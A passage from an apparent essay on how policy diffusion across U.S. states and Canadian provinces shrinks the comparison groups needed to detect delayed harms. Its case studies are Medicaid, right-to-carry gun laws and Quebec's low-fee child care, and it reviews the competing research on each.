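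A state that waits can learn from another state's results without risking a failure of its own. Economists have modelled states' incentives to experiment, notably Steven Callander and Bård Harstad in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015). The usual worry is that this free-riding leaves too few states willing to go first. When a harm is delayed, however, free-riding also helps, because every waiting state remains untreated and can serve as a comparison. This benefit ends when the waiting states are satisfied with the results and adopt the pioneer's policy, which may happen years before the harm appears.

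### How many states remain untreated

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, collected the adoption dates of 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. They took 549 from a database that political scientists had built and 53 from economics working papers that evaluated state laws. They covered the 48 states other than Alaska and Hawaii.

On average, a policy from the database reached 24 states and one from the economics papers reached 27. The policies from the papers left an average of 44% of states untreated, close to the 40% of never-treated units that Hull found in published studies. Repeals are rare, so the database doesn't record them, and a state that adopts a policy seldom returns to the comparison group.

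Until the 1980s, a state that had not yet adopted a given policy had, on average, about a 3% chance of adopting it in any one year. Since the 1990s the chance has been about 5%. At a constant 3%, about 35 of the 48 states would still be untreated after ten years and 19 after thirty. At a constant 5%, about 29 would be untreated after ten years and 10 after thirty. Either rate would leave plenty of comparison states for studying a harm that takes a decade to appear.

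However, laws vary widely around this average. A law with a 10% chance of adoption each year would leave 17 states without it after ten years and 2 after thirty. DellaVigna and Kim's sampling also skews the average in both directions. They follow each policy only from its first adoption to its last, which makes laws that stalled look faster than they were. They also drop policies that spread over less than three years, which are the most likely to have left no states for comparison.

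Counting adopters after ten years gives a better idea of the range:

| When the first state adopted | 1–10 states | 11–20 states | 21–30 states | More than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s–70s (148 policies) | 57% | 24% | 10% | 9% |
| 1980s–90s (167 policies) | 54% | 22% | 11% | 13% |
| 2000s–10s (46 policies) | 33% | 37% | 15% | 15% |

Policies now spread faster, mainly because fewer stop at ten states and more reach between 11 and 20. The share that pass 20 rose from 19% to 25% to 30%, but with only 46 recent policies the increase could easily be chance, and DellaVigna and Kim report no change. Even in the latest period, 85% of policies had at least 18 untreated states in their tenth year. The count covers only policies that span at least ten years, so it may miss a law that spread nationwide in five.

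Mallinson and Jansa found 83 policies that began to spread in 1964 or later and reached at least 42 states, and 18 of these reached all fifty. Some policies spread slowly. New Hampshire started a state lottery in 1964, 27 states had one by 1986, and 44 had one by 2013. If lotteries had caused a harm that took twenty years to appear, nearly half the states would still have had no lottery when it appeared in New Hampshire.

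### The growing influence of party

DellaVigna and Kim also asked which earlier adopters best predict the next one. For every state and policy, they took the third of other states that were closest by some measure, such as distance, and calculated an index, from −1 to +1, of whether more of them had adopted the policy than chance would suggest. Suppose 16 of the other 47 states have a policy. If 5 of the 15 nearest states are among them, the index for distance is 0.01, since chance would produce about 5. If 10 are, the index is 0.998. They calculated the same index for population and economy, for the Republican share of the vote and for party control of the state government, where they used the states under the same control instead of the closest third.

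From the 1950s to the 1990s, distance was the best predictor overall. Its coefficient was 0.36 in the 1970s and 0.42 in the 2010s, so neighbours still matter. But between those two decades, the coefficient for vote share rose from 0.10 to 0.48. For states where one party held the governorship and both houses, the coefficient for party control rose from 0.12 to 0.64, making it the strongest predictor.

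A coefficient of 0.64 means that moving the index from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of adoption by about 1.9. A state with a 5% yearly chance would go up to about 9% if states under the same party had adopted in force, and down to about 2.7% if they had conspicuously stayed out. Imagine 24 states of each kind, with these chances holding throughout:

| Untreated states | At the start | After 10 years | After 30 years |
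|---|---|---|---|
| Governed by the party that favours the law | 24 | 9 | 1 |
| Governed by the party that opposes it | 24 | 18 | 11 |

The totals are close to the 29 and 10 for a uniform 5%, but here, after thirty years, the comparison group consists almost entirely of states run by one party.

These are correlations, and states under the same party might have voters who want the same things. DellaVigna and Kim tested this by controlling for voters' policy views, as measured in surveys, and for migration between states. The coefficient for party control in recent decades fell only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55. They also looked at states that switched from divided government to one-party control. Between 1990 and 2020, a switch added about 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of passing a law that leaned toward the new governing party, relative to laws that leaned the other way. Before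 1990, a switch made no difference. The recent effect is large compared with the average chance of 5% a year, and it is the best evidence that parties themselves are driving adoption.

For the policies in the economics papers, DellaVigna and Kim found that party control mattered about as much when a policy worked as when it didn't. In the 2000s and 2010s, the coefficient for party control was 0.59 for policies with good measured effects and 0.62 for those with bad, mixed or no effects. These results don't suggest that evidence of success overrides party, but each group had only 18 or 19 policies, and many of the evaluations appeared after states had made their choices, too late for legislators to use.

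The party pattern may also be partly a feature of a law's early years. Mallinson and Jansa repeatedly re-estimated the spread of each of their 83 policies, adding later adopters each time, and the apparent causes often changed. For example, a 2018 study that Mallinson co-wrote found that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states, but the pattern disappeared when he and his co-author updated the data. Some states that now seem to be holding out for partisan reasons may therefore just be slow to adopt.

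### Two Medicaid rollouts

Congress created Medicaid in July 1965 and left each state free to join. From January 1966 the federal government paid between 50% and 83% of a participating state's costs if the state covered certain groups. Twenty-six states joined within a year, 37 within two and nearly all within four. About half of the states that had not yet joined did so in each of the first two years, compared with an average of 3% a year for state policies in that period. How a state voted in presidential elections did not predict when it joined.

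The 2014 expansion extended Medicaid to adults earning up to 138% of the federal poverty line. It offered states better terms than the original program, since the federal government paid the whole cost for newly eligible people at first and 90% later. Adoption started almost as quickly as it had in 1966, with 24 states expanding at the beginning of 2014 in DellaVigna and Kim's data. Only 14 more had expanded by 2021, roughly a tenth of the remaining states each year. The twelve that had not were mostly Republican, and two of them had expanded by 2024.

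Need does not explain why some states delayed or refused the 2014 expansion. Those states were more Republican, and DellaVigna and Kim found that the expansion would have covered a larger share of their population. The two programmes offered similar terms nearly fifty years apart, yet the less generous one, from 1966, spread nationwide. Two cases can't prove that partisanship caused the difference, but they fit the pattern in the other 600 policies.

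### What researchers could learn from each

By the time a child born in one of the first Medicaid states in 1966 turned four, almost every other state had the programme too. Comparing states with and without Medicaid could therefore show what a few years of coverage did, but not whether children who had it grew into healthier adults.

Andrew Goodman-Bacon nevertheless studied that question in *The Long-Run Effects of Childhood Insurance Coverage* (2021), using differences in eligibility. Even when every state has a programme, some cover a much larger share of people than others. Suppose coverage in childhood adds 4 points to an adult's health score. The average adult score eventually rises by 0.8 points in a state where 20% of children qualify, and by 0.2 in a state where 5% qualify. Dividing the 0.6-point difference by the 15-percentage-point difference in eligibility recovers the 4-point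 effect, even if both states joined on the same day. People born too early to have been covered as children remain untreated, so their scores show how much adults in the two states differed before the programme.

This is an exception to the rule that comparison fails once everyone has adopted. In the example of communities A and D, if the policy had reached four times as many people in A as in D, the harm would have shown up as a gap between them even if both adopted it in the same year.

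The method still relies on parallel trends, and states with many poor children may have been changing in other ways. It also misses any effect that reaches everyone equally. If Medicaid raised doctors' fees by the same amount across the country, comparing high-eligibility with low-eligibility states would not reveal it. Some policies, such as a national change to the school curriculum, give everybody the same dose, which leaves no difference in exposure to compare.

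The 2014 expansion was easier to study than the 1966 introduction because some states refused it. Baker and colleagues used counties in those states as the untreated group when they compared death rates over five years. As long as the ten remaining states hold out, researchers can extend that comparison to effects that take fifteen or twenty years to appear.

A vanished comparison group can also hide a delayed benefit, and the algebra is the same as for a delayed harm with the signs reversed. The cost of insuring a child through Medicaid appears in the next budget, while any gain in adult health or earnings arrives decades later. If every state joins at once and the gain is spread evenly, the programme looks like an expense with little benefit, and a legislature may cut it even though it works.

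When a policy is beneficial, people in the states that refuse it are worse off. The states that refused the Medicaid expansion were the ones where it would have covered the most people, so the better evidence about Medicaid came partly from poor adults going without it. Those states did not refuse in order to provide evidence for the others.

### Comparison states from the other party

Polarization keeps some states from adopting a law, often for years, whether or not the early results are good. Brandeis's argument for state experiments did not guarantee such holdouts. A legislature that rejects a law because the other party likes it will not adopt it just because many other states have. As in the models, this stubbornness helps in detecting a delayed harm, because it preserves a comparison group.

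States adopt many laws along party lines. If the same 25 states expand Medicaid, raise the minimum wage and tighten gun laws in the same few years, comparing them with the other 25 measures the combined effect of all three. A benefit from one law could mask a slow harm from another. Researchers can partly separate the effects by using states that broke with their party on a single law, but there will be fewer of these states if the parties are more disciplined.

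However, partisan diffusion can leave nearby states untreated. DellaVigna and Kim simulated the spread of a policy that begins in California. It spread largely through the West with the coefficients of the 1990s, but with those of the 2010s it went to Oregon, Washington and the politically similar Northeast, while Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it. A researcher might well prefer Arizona to a distant state as a comparison for California, since the two share a border and a regional economy. DellaVigna and Kim also found no sign that outcomes such as income, poverty and opioid deaths had become more alike among politically similar states between the early 1980s and the late 2000s. This is mild support for comparing one party's states with the other's, although their data on these outcomes stop in 2010 and parallel trends require more than similar levels.

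Even a good comparison helps only if somebody acts on it. Gilardi and Wasserfallen expect a government with strong ideological convictions to select the evidence that suits it, and party predicts the spread of effective and ineffective policies about equally well. So if a harm appeared in year ten in one party's states, their governments might dismiss the better results in the other party's states. I expect the damage would last longer than in a country where states copied success more readily, but it would be confined to the adopting states, and the evidence would still exist when the other party took power.

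Party conflict preserves a comparison group only for policies on which the parties disagree. The policies that Mallinson and Jansa found in at least 42 states include living wills, bans on hazing and heavier penalties for shoplifting. Few politicians would campaign against any of them. If one of these laws caused harm that took years to appear, its broad appeal would have left few states without it for comparison.

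## Right-to-carry gun laws: a shrinking pool of comparison states

Right-to-carry gun laws spread until few states were left for comparison, despite party conflict over guns. In 1977, 45 states had no such law. By 2014 only eight still lacked one, and in 2022 the Supreme Court ruled against the kind of permit rules that six of them used.

A right-to-carry law, also called a shall-issue law, requires officials to issue a concealed-handgun permit to anyone who meets fixed conditions, such as passing a background check. Under a may-issue law, officials can turn down an otherwise qualified applicant, usually for not showing a special need to carry a gun. In 1993, for example, a Virginia court found that Douglas Mack was of good character but refused him a permit. The court reasoned that most citizens sometimes carry cash or valuables in their cars, and that everybody would qualify if that were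 enough. Virginia dropped the requirement to show need in 1995, and applications rose sharply.

Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2017), in *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime*, list the date on which each state's law took effect:

| Law took effect | States | States still without one |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1977 | Alabama, Connecticut, New Hampshire, Vermont, Washington | 45 |
| 1980–87 | Florida, Indiana, Maine, North Dakota, South Dakota | 40 |
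| 1989–91 | Georgia, Idaho, Mississippi, Montana, Oregon, Pennsylvania, West Virginia | 33 |
| 1994–96 | Alaska, Arizona, Arkansas, Kentucky, Louisiana, Nevada, North Carolina, Oklahoma, South Carolina, Tennessee, Texas, Utah, Virginia, Wyoming | 19 |
| 2001–07 | Colorado, Kansas, Michigan, Minnesota, Missouri, Nebraska, New Mexico, Ohio | 11 |
| 2011–14 | Illinois, Iowa, Wisconsin | 8 |

### Many comparison states, few years of data

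The economists John Lott and David Mustard started the debate in 1997 with a study of the years 1977 to 1992. They reported that violent crime fell after states adopted right-to-carry laws, and argued that criminals avoid victims who might be armed. They had 33 states without such a law for comparison but little time to observe its effects, because seven of the twelve states that adopted one during those years had done so less than four years before the data ended.

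Donohue and colleagues think the article may well have encouraged legislatures to pass these laws. But by their own dates, fourteen states passed them between 1994 and 1996, before it appeared, and eleven did so in the seventeen years afterwards, so the article can explain only some of the adoptions.

In 2005 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the question with data up to 2000. Fifteen of the sixteen members judged that the estimates changed too much with the choice of control variables to support any conclusion. The sixteenth, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, thought there was evidence that the laws had reduced murder.

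Fourteen more years of data did not remove this sensitivity. When Donohue and colleagues ran Lott and Mustard's regression on data up to 2014, it no longer showed a significant change in violent crime, but it showed a 10% increase when they replaced its 36 demographic variables with six. Their preferred regression, which also controls for police numbers and imprisonment, showed a 9% increase. In a version that tested for a change in the trend of violent crime instead of its level, they found none.

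Donohue and colleagues defend their choice of control variables with trends from before adoption. With Lott and Mustard's control variables, violent crime in the adopting states fell relative to the other states for a decade before the laws took effect, which violates the parallel trends assumption. With their own, the two groups moved together for the last eight years before adoption. This is a good reason to prefer their regression, although it can't show that the groups would have kept moving together without the laws.

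The raw figures give some reason for doubt. In 1977 the places that never adopted a law (eight states and the District of Columbia) had 669 violent crimes per 100,000 people, and the states that adopted one later had 389. By 2014 the rates had fallen to 386 and 372. Keeping strict permit rules may have helped the places without the law narrow the gap, or they may have been recovering from troubles that had hit them harder, such as the crack epidemic.

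### How to build a synthetic Texas

Synthetic control compares each treated place with a weighted mix of untreated places chosen to match the treated place's past. The economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003, and Donohue and colleagues applied it to 33 states that adopted right-to-carry laws between 1981 and 2007.

Texas's right-to-carry law, for example, took effect in January 1996. Its donor pool, meaning the untreated states that can go into the mix, consisted of thirteen states that had no such law in 1996 and did not adopt one in the next ten years. Excluding states that adopted earlier avoids the forbidden comparisons that can distort the older regressions.

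A computer then searches for the weights that best reproduce violent crime in Texas from 1977 to 1995. No weight can be negative, and together they must add up to one. Ten of the thirteen states got a weight of zero, which left:

synthetic Texas = 0.577 × California + 0.326 × Wisconsin + 0.097 × Nebraska

After 1996 the weights stay fixed, and the mix stands in for a Texas without the law. In 2006 the real Texas had 517.3 violent crimes per 100,000 people and the synthetic one had 429.6, a gap of 20.4%. The real Texas was already 3.6% above the synthetic one in 1996, and subtracting that initial gap leaves an estimated effect of 16.9%.

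In a 2010 book, Lott quoted a Texas district attorney who had opposed the law and changed his mind after seeing how things went. Violent crime in Texas had fallen by about 20% in ten years, but in the synthetic Texas it fell by 31%. If that estimate is right, the law did harm that nobody living in Texas could have noticed, because crime around them was falling.

Ten years after adoption, violent crime in the adopting states was on average 14.3% higher than in their synthetic controls, weighted by population. With Lott and Mustard's variables the figure was 14.2%, so the choice of variables made little difference here. Estimates for single states were much noisier, ranging from a 16.5% fall in Maine to an 80.2% rise in Montana. Maine's estimate is hard to trust because its violent crime was already 38% below that of its synthetic control when the law took effect.

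To see whether chance could produce such an average, Donohue and colleagues randomly assigned adoption dates to states 500 times and repeated the calculation each time. Only 3.2% of the random assignments produced an average effect in the tenth year as large as the one estimated from the real dates.

The estimated harm grew slowly, from about zero in the first year to 4.7% in the fourth and 6.9% in the fifth. In the fourth year, 19% of the random sets gave an estimate at least as large, and the real estimate was not statistically significant at the 5% level until the eighth year. So a study that followed each state for four years would have found nothing conclusive. A gradual rise is plausible if the harm comes partly from stolen guns, which accumulate, but the estimates don't identify the cause.

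For murder, the estimated increase after ten years was 4.3%, well within the range of chance. Donohue and colleagues note that adopting states also hired more police and imprisoned more people, which may have held murder down. Adjusting for this raised the estimate to 9.0%, still not statistically significant. They also tested the method by pretending that each state had adopted its law five years early. A sound method should find almost no effect before the real law took effect. The estimated effect was 3.2% for violent crime, which was not statistically significant, but 7.8% for murder, so their murder estimates deserve less trust, whether they are used to argue for or against an effect.

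### Which states were left to compare

Applying Donohue and colleagues' rule for the donor pool to their adoption dates shows how quickly the pool shrank. For this purpose, they count a law from the first year it was in force for most of the year.

| Year of adoption | Adopting states | States in the donor pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1 | 28 |
| 1986 | 2 | 22 |
| 1988–90 | 7 | 19 |
| 1992 | 1 | 18 |
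| 1995–96 | 11 | 13 |
| 1997 | 3 | 11 |
| 2001 | 1 | 10 |
| 2003 | 2 | 9 |
| 2004–07 | 5 | 8 |

The pool is smaller than the number of states without a law at the time of adoption, because a donor has to stay untreated for the full ten years. Following states for twenty years would shrink it further, leaving South Dakota, which adopted its law in 1985, with 13 donors instead of 28, and Texas with 8 instead of 13.

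The pool also became less varied. Ohio, Missouri and New Mexico adopted right-to-carry laws in 2004, and Kansas and Nebraska did in 2007. The only donors for all five were California, Delaware, Hawaii, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Rhode Island, all of which are coastal and none of which is much like Kansas.

Across the 33 adopting states, California contributed the most, an average of 18.1%, largely because it stood in for several populous states. Hawaii was second at 15.2% and appeared in 18 of the 33 mixes, more than any other state. It made up 27.9% of synthetic Virginia.

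Hawaii is an odd substitute for Virginia, but it has the advantage of being so far away that few of Virginia's guns are likely to reach it. Guns bought in states with loose laws often end up in states with strict ones. In New Jersey, about three-quarters of the traceable guns that authorities recovered between 2012 and 2016 came from states with weaker laws. If right-to-carry laws increase gun theft and some of the stolen guns reach New Jersey, crime there rises too, and New Jersey no longer shows what happens without the law. Researchers call this contamination of the comparison group, and it would hide part of the harm.

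### The dispute over the estimates

The economist Carlisle Moody and the researcher Thomas Marvell have defended the opposite view for years. In *Do Right to Carry Laws Increase Violent Crime?*, Moody and Marvell (2019) called the estimates of Donohue and colleagues "fragile and most likely incorrect". They objected to weighting the regressions by population, which lets a few large states dominate. They also argued that a synthetic control ignores changes in the major causes of crime after a law takes effect. In their own synthetic control analysis, crime rose in some states and fell in others, with no significant net effect on murder or violent crime across the 33 states.

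In their reply, *RTC Laws Increase Violent Crime*, Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2019) alleged that serious coding errors affected every estimate in the critique. They also rejected its suggested changes to the method.

Two of the objections are weaker than the others. Population weighting does not explain the synthetic control result, because the median effect, which counts every state equally, was 12.3%. Leaving out later changes in policing and imprisonment could bias the estimates, but it would probably make them understate the harm, because adopting states expanded both more than other states did.

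The objection to the donor states is harder to dismiss. In *Specifying the Problem of Gun Control Research* (2019), NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, mocked the use of Hawaii as a large part of synthetic Minnesota. It argued that states differ in lasting ways, such as their history and attitudes to guns, and that this problem gets worse as the pool of comparison states shrinks.

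Donohue and colleagues had tried to address this concern by removing donor states. Leaving out Hawaii raised the estimate slightly, and leaving out any single state never brought it below 12.0%. Leaving out California, New York and Hawaii together reduced it to 8.9%, which was still statistically significant. No single donor therefore produces the result, but these tests can't show whether the states that kept may-issue rules would, as a group, have followed a different path from the adopters even without the change in law.

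Synthetic control also leaves researchers many choices of data and model. In *Debate over effect of reduced prosecutions on urban homicides* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, Andy Wheeler describes a dispute about Philadelphia. One study attributed about 70 extra homicides a year to a prosecutor's policies. Its critics tried other reasonable choices, and quite a few of the resulting estimates showed fewer homicides. Averaging over 33 states, as Donohue and colleagues did, makes such a reversal less likely, but Moody and Marvell used the same method and reached a different answer.

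As recently as 2022, Moody and Lott reported that right-to-carry and permitless-carry laws reduce homicide, using data up to 2014. Bondy, Cai and Donohue (2023), in *Estimating the Effect of U.S. Concealed Carry Laws on Homicide*, rechecked their work and concluded that it was biased because the laws' effects varied among states. They also found that the model failed the test of parallel trends and that removing a few observations changed the results considerably.

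A third possibility is that the laws have little effect. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, notes that people who carry guns legally may be unlikely either to commit crimes or to become victims of them. Much violence takes place among young criminals who could not get a permit under either system. This argument is weaker if the laws cause harm through people other than permit holders. *Study Finds Right to Carry Laws Lead to Higher Gun Crime*, from NCJA, an association of criminal justice agencies, reports that Donohue, Bondy and two co-authors studied 47 large cities from 1979 to 2019 and found 29% more violent gun crime after right-to-carry laws. They attributed about two-thirds of the increase to gun theft and less effective policing.

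Donohue wrote or co-wrote much of the work that finds harm, and Lott, Moody and Marvell wrote much of the work that disputes it, so an outside review is useful. RAND, a research organisation, rates the evidence on American gun laws by the number and quality of the studies behind each claim. *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (RAND, 2020) found only limited evidence that right-to-carry laws may increase violent crime, and inconclusive evidence on homicide. By *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), RAND had given its highest rating, "supportive", to the claim that these laws increase firearm violence. Its final scheduled review (RAND, 2026) drew on 207 studies, three times as many as its first, and highlighted stronger evidence on a different policy, permits to buy a gun.

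Since the National Research Council's report, outside opinion has therefore moved towards the view that right-to-carry laws cause harm. The size of the effect is less certain, and so is the laws' effect on murder, where Donohue and colleagues' synthetic controls performed poorly. More studies can't fully make up for the shortage of comparison states, because anything unusual about the few may-issue states affects every study that uses them for comparison.

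### The Supreme Court removes the last may-issue states

In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down New York's requirement that applicants show "proper cause" for carrying a handgun. The majority relied on the text of the Second Amendment and the history of gun regulation, and did not weigh the laws' effects on crime. New York, California, Hawaii, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey then had to replace officials' discretion over permits with objective conditions. The other two states in Donohue and colleagues' final donor pool, Delaware and Rhode Island, still gave officials some discretion by law, but the Court observed that they appeared to operate much like shall-issue states.

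The ruling left almost no states where officials can still refuse a permit because the applicant has not shown a need for it. Researchers can still use data from before 2022, which cover the full ten years for most adopting states. But Illinois's law took effect in 2014, so the six states could serve as its untreated comparison for only eight years.

People may now apply the reasoning that persuaded the Texas district attorney to the six states. California Insider's *Gun Safety Violent Crime Drops as More Americans Pack Heat* reports that violent crime has fallen in all six since the ruling, and that New Jersey's murder rate fell from 3.9 per 100,000 people in 2022 to 2.4 in 2024. But murder fell across the country in those years, so we can't tell from the decline alone whether wider gun carrying helped, did harm or made no difference.

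The timing of *Bruen* had nothing to do with crime in New Jersey, which is an advantage for research because states that choose a law themselves may do so in response to rising or falling crime. But a comparison state is hard to find. Texas has had a right-to-carry law since 1996, so using it would be a forbidden comparison, and a misleading one unless the law's effect there has stopped changing. Donohue and colleagues followed states for only ten years, so their estimates don't show when, or whether, the effect levels off.

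Researchers can also compare places where many people get permits with places where few do, as they did with eligibility for the original Medicaid programme. According to California Insider, the number of permit holders rose from 1,212 in 2022 to 57,245 in 2025 in New Jersey, and from none to 4,000 in Hawaii. Donohue and colleagues wanted to use permit numbers, but no record covered every state and year. The comparison would also need to account for people who apply because crime near them is already rising.

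In many states, permit counts no longer measure how many people carry guns, because nobody needs a permit to carry one. Parker's *Guns in Public* counts 29 states that have passed permitless-carry laws since 2013, which leaves roughly twenty where researchers can still see what happens when a permit is required. Nearly all of these are shall-issue states, so researchers can't use them to learn what may-issue rules would have done.

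Susan Parker's study, *Jumping the Gun* (2026), compared police agencies in eleven states that adopted permitless carry between 2015 and 2019 with agencies in states that did not. In the twelve months after adoption, violent crime was about 7% higher than it would otherwise have been, and assaults with firearms about 12% higher. Assaults without firearms did not change significantly, which makes a general rise in violence a less likely explanation.

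Parker also found that firearm assaults began to rise after the laws passed but before they took effect. Existing gun owners may have started carrying more often as soon as they heard about the laws. A study that used those months as its untreated baseline would understate the increase.

The study covers one year after adoption in mostly rural states, and Parker regards the longer-term effects as an open question. Texas, Florida and Ohio have adopted permitless carry since 2020. If the longer-term effects take ten years to emerge, as Donohue and colleagues estimate for right-to-carry laws, researchers will need a reasonable number of states to keep requiring permits into the 2030s.

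## Quebec's low-fee child care: a delayed harm reported while other provinces held out

Unlike researchers studying right-to-carry laws, who ran short of comparison states, those studying child care in Canada had plenty of time to compare provinces. Quebec introduced low-fee care in 1997, and the other nine provinces went without it for more than twenty years. In that time the first eligible children grew up, and economists reported signs that the programme had harmed some of them. The federal government then funded low-fee care nationwide.

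### The programme and its early success

Quebec offered child care for 5 Canadian dollars a day, whether or not the parents worked. Four-year-olds became eligible in September 1997, three-year-olds in 1998, two-year-olds in 1999 and younger children in 2000. The price rose to $7 in 2004. The number of regulated places more than doubled between 1997 and 2005, but long waiting lists remained.

Baker, Gruber and Milligan measured the programme's early effects in *Universal Childcare, Maternal Labor Supply, and Family Well-Being* (2005). They used difference-in-differences on a national survey of about 2,000 children at each age, comparing Quebec with the other provinces before the programme (1994 to 1997) and after it (2000 to 2003). They left out single parents because changes to welfare and family benefits affected them at the same time. They published the study as a journal article in 2008.

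The share of children under five in care rose by 14.7 percentage points more in Quebec than elsewhere, from a base of 41.5%. Their mothers' employment rate rose by 7.7 points more, from 53%. About a third of the new care seems to have replaced informal arrangements that parents had not reported. The extra taxes mothers paid and the savings on child benefits covered roughly 40% of the subsidy.

The benefit to mothers kept growing, so an evaluation of the programme's first few years would have missed much of it. Baker, Gruber and Milligan (2026), in *Investing in Mothers?*, found that mothers were still more likely to work long after their children had outgrown child care, and that their hourly wages had also risen. The extra taxes these mothers pay and the lower benefits they receive over their working lives may recover between 75% and 117% of the programme's upfront cost.

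### Worse behaviour and health among young children

In the same early survey data, parents in Quebec reported more anxiety and aggression in children under five, and weaker motor and social skills in those under four, compared with parents in the other provinces. Anxiety scores rose by about 12%. The share of children in excellent health fell by 5.3 percentage points, and more children had ear, nose and throat infections. Parents also described themselves as more hostile and less consistent with their children, and mothers' depression scores rose by 10%.

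These are averages over all young children, most of whom would have had the same care without the programme. Baker, Gruber and Milligan estimated that the programme changed the child's care or the mother's employment for 7.7% to 19.5% of children. If only those children were affected, their anxiety scores must have risen by 63% to 159%, and rises that large are a reason to be cautious about the size of the estimates.

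As a check, the three economists looked at children aged 6 to 11 who had been too old for the programme. If something other than the programme had been making Quebec's children more aggressive or hyperactive, these older children should have changed too, and they did not. But their anxiety rose by about as much as the younger children's. The subsidised after-school care that Quebec also introduced might explain this, or something unrelated to child care might have raised anxiety in both groups.

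Parents under stress may also judge their children more harshly, though this is less likely to explain the results for infections or for skills such as counting to ten. The problems may also have been real but temporary. Children who start group care catch colds and fight with other children, and those who stay at home until kindergarten may go through this later. If so, the effect should have been larger for children without siblings, who were less used to being around other children. Baker, Gruber and Milligan found no consistent difference, but they considered the question open because data on the children's later lives were "not yet available".

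### Waiting for the children to grow up

No amount of money or statistical skill could have produced those data sooner. Children who were four in 1997 did not turn 14 until 2007, and they had been eligible for only one year. The eligibility dates in the online appendix to *The Long-Run Impacts of a Universal Child Care Program* give this timetable:

| Year of birth | Years of eligibility | Turned 14 | Turned 19 |
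|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0 | 2006 | 2011 |
| 1993 | 1 | 2007 | 2012 |
| 1997 | 3 | 2011 | 2016 |
| 2000 | 5 | 2014 | 2019 |

*Non-Cognitive Deficits and Young Adult Outcomes* (Baker, Gruber and Milligan, 2015) gave the first long-run results, when the oldest children who had been eligible for all five years were only 15. The final version, *The Long-Run Impacts of a Universal Child Care Program* (2019), concluded that the behavioural problems had lasted into school age, and that children with more access to the programme later had worse health, lower life satisfaction and higher crime rates.

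Anxiety among children aged 5 to 9 rose by 24% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread. That would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. *Measuring the Long-Term Effects of Early, Extensive Day Care*, an article from the Institute for Family Studies, an American family-policy think tank, cites the final draft and reports increases of 19% of a standard deviation in aggression and 13% in hyperactivity. Boys accounted for most of both increases. Kottelenberg and Lehrer, in *Does Quebec's Subsidized Child Care Policy Give Boys and Girls an Equal Start?*, found no significant difference between the sexes in the average effects.

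The health results differed between the two surveys. According to January 2016 slides by Baker, Gruber and Milligan, young people who had been eligible for the programme rated their general health slightly worse in one national survey, by 0.08 standard deviations, but their life satisfaction was about the same. In the second survey their life satisfaction was 0.37 standard deviations lower, while the decline in general health could have been due to chance. Neither survey showed worse mental health, which is odd if the programme caused lasting anxiety.

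Test scores were mixed. On Canadian tests, eligible teenagers did somewhat worse in mathematics and about the same in reading and science. On PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, they did better in mathematics, but the size of the gain depended on how the economists classified pupils tested in 2009, who had been eligible for one year at most. The gain was 0.26 standard deviations when they counted these pupils as treated, but it fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant when they counted them as untreated.

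The crime results attracted the most attention. Baker, Gruber and Milligan used police and court records, which do not depend on what parents notice. In the final draft, eligibility raised criminal accusations by 19% and convictions by 22%. In the 2016 slides, the estimated rise in accusations was only 4% to 7%, depending on the method, so the size of the increase is much less certain than it appears from the 19% figure alone.

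Police accused teenagers in Quebec of crimes less often than teenagers elsewhere, even after the programme began. The gap narrowed as years of eligibility increased, according to the American Economic Association's *The downside of universal child care* (2019). A parent or police officer in Quebec would have seen only that youth crime was relatively low, much as Texans saw only that violent crime was falling.

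The timing of the change supports the idea that the programme caused it. Among 14-year-olds, the gap with the other provinces shrank after 2007, when the first eligible children reached that age. Among 19-year-olds, it stayed fairly constant until 2012 and then began to close. A change in Quebec's policing or economy would probably have affected both ages in the same year. But a reform of Quebec's school curriculum reached almost the same birth cohorts as the child care programme, and in 2016 the three economists acknowledged they could not rule it out as a cause.

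### Objections and replies

Advocates of the programme objected that the 2015 paper did not follow children who had attended child care. As Child Care Canada (2015) reported, the paper compared whole provinces without identifying which children had a place or measuring their hours and the quality of their care. Quebec did not have enough places for half its children under four until 2005.

In *Economist Kevin Milligan responds to critics of his controversial new paper*, Milligan replied that comparing users with non-users would be worse, because families who choose child care differ from those who don't. Comparing provinces avoids that problem, but the result can't show whether the trouble came from poor centres, long hours, mothers' work or something else, and those causes call for different remedies.

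Many critics suspected poor quality. An assessment of Quebec's child care between 2000 and 2003 rated just over 60% of the settings it visited as "minimal", meaning children were safe but learned little. Only about a quarter were good or better. On a seven-point scale, the non-profit centres central to the programme averaged 4.58, for-profit centres 3.69 and unregulated carers, who were outside the programme, 3.60.

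Baker, Gruber and Milligan answered with scores on similar scales from other countries, such as 4.34 for British preschools, 4.47 for a German sample and 3.0 for the Netherlands. Quebec's care was therefore fairly ordinary, which makes the results more relevant to other places that expand child care, but does not imply that excellent care would have done the same harm. The three economists also said they could not meaningfully compare Quebec with many Scandinavian countries, whose care has a particularly good reputation.

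Disadvantaged children may have gained from the programme. Kottelenberg and Lehrer (2016), in *Targeted or Universal Coverage?*, estimated its effect at different points in the range of developmental test scores. Scores rose for children of single parents, especially those who scored lowest. In two-parent families, they generally fell for children between the 10th and 50th percentiles and hardly changed for those in the top half. But Haeck, Lefebvre and Merrigan (2015), in *Canadian evidence on ten years of universal preschool policies*, found that the reform had not made children readier for school and might have harmed those from low-income families.

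Milligan accepts that the most disadvantaged children have the most to gain. In an interview for Samuels's (2018) *Long-Term Study of Universal Preschool in Quebec Yields Sobering Outcomes*, he suggested that many children in Quebec had left a good home environment for a worse one in child care. His explanation fits the gains among children of single parents. It fits less well with Kottelenberg and Lehrer's finding that high scorers in two-parent families lost nothing, since many of them presumably had good care at home.

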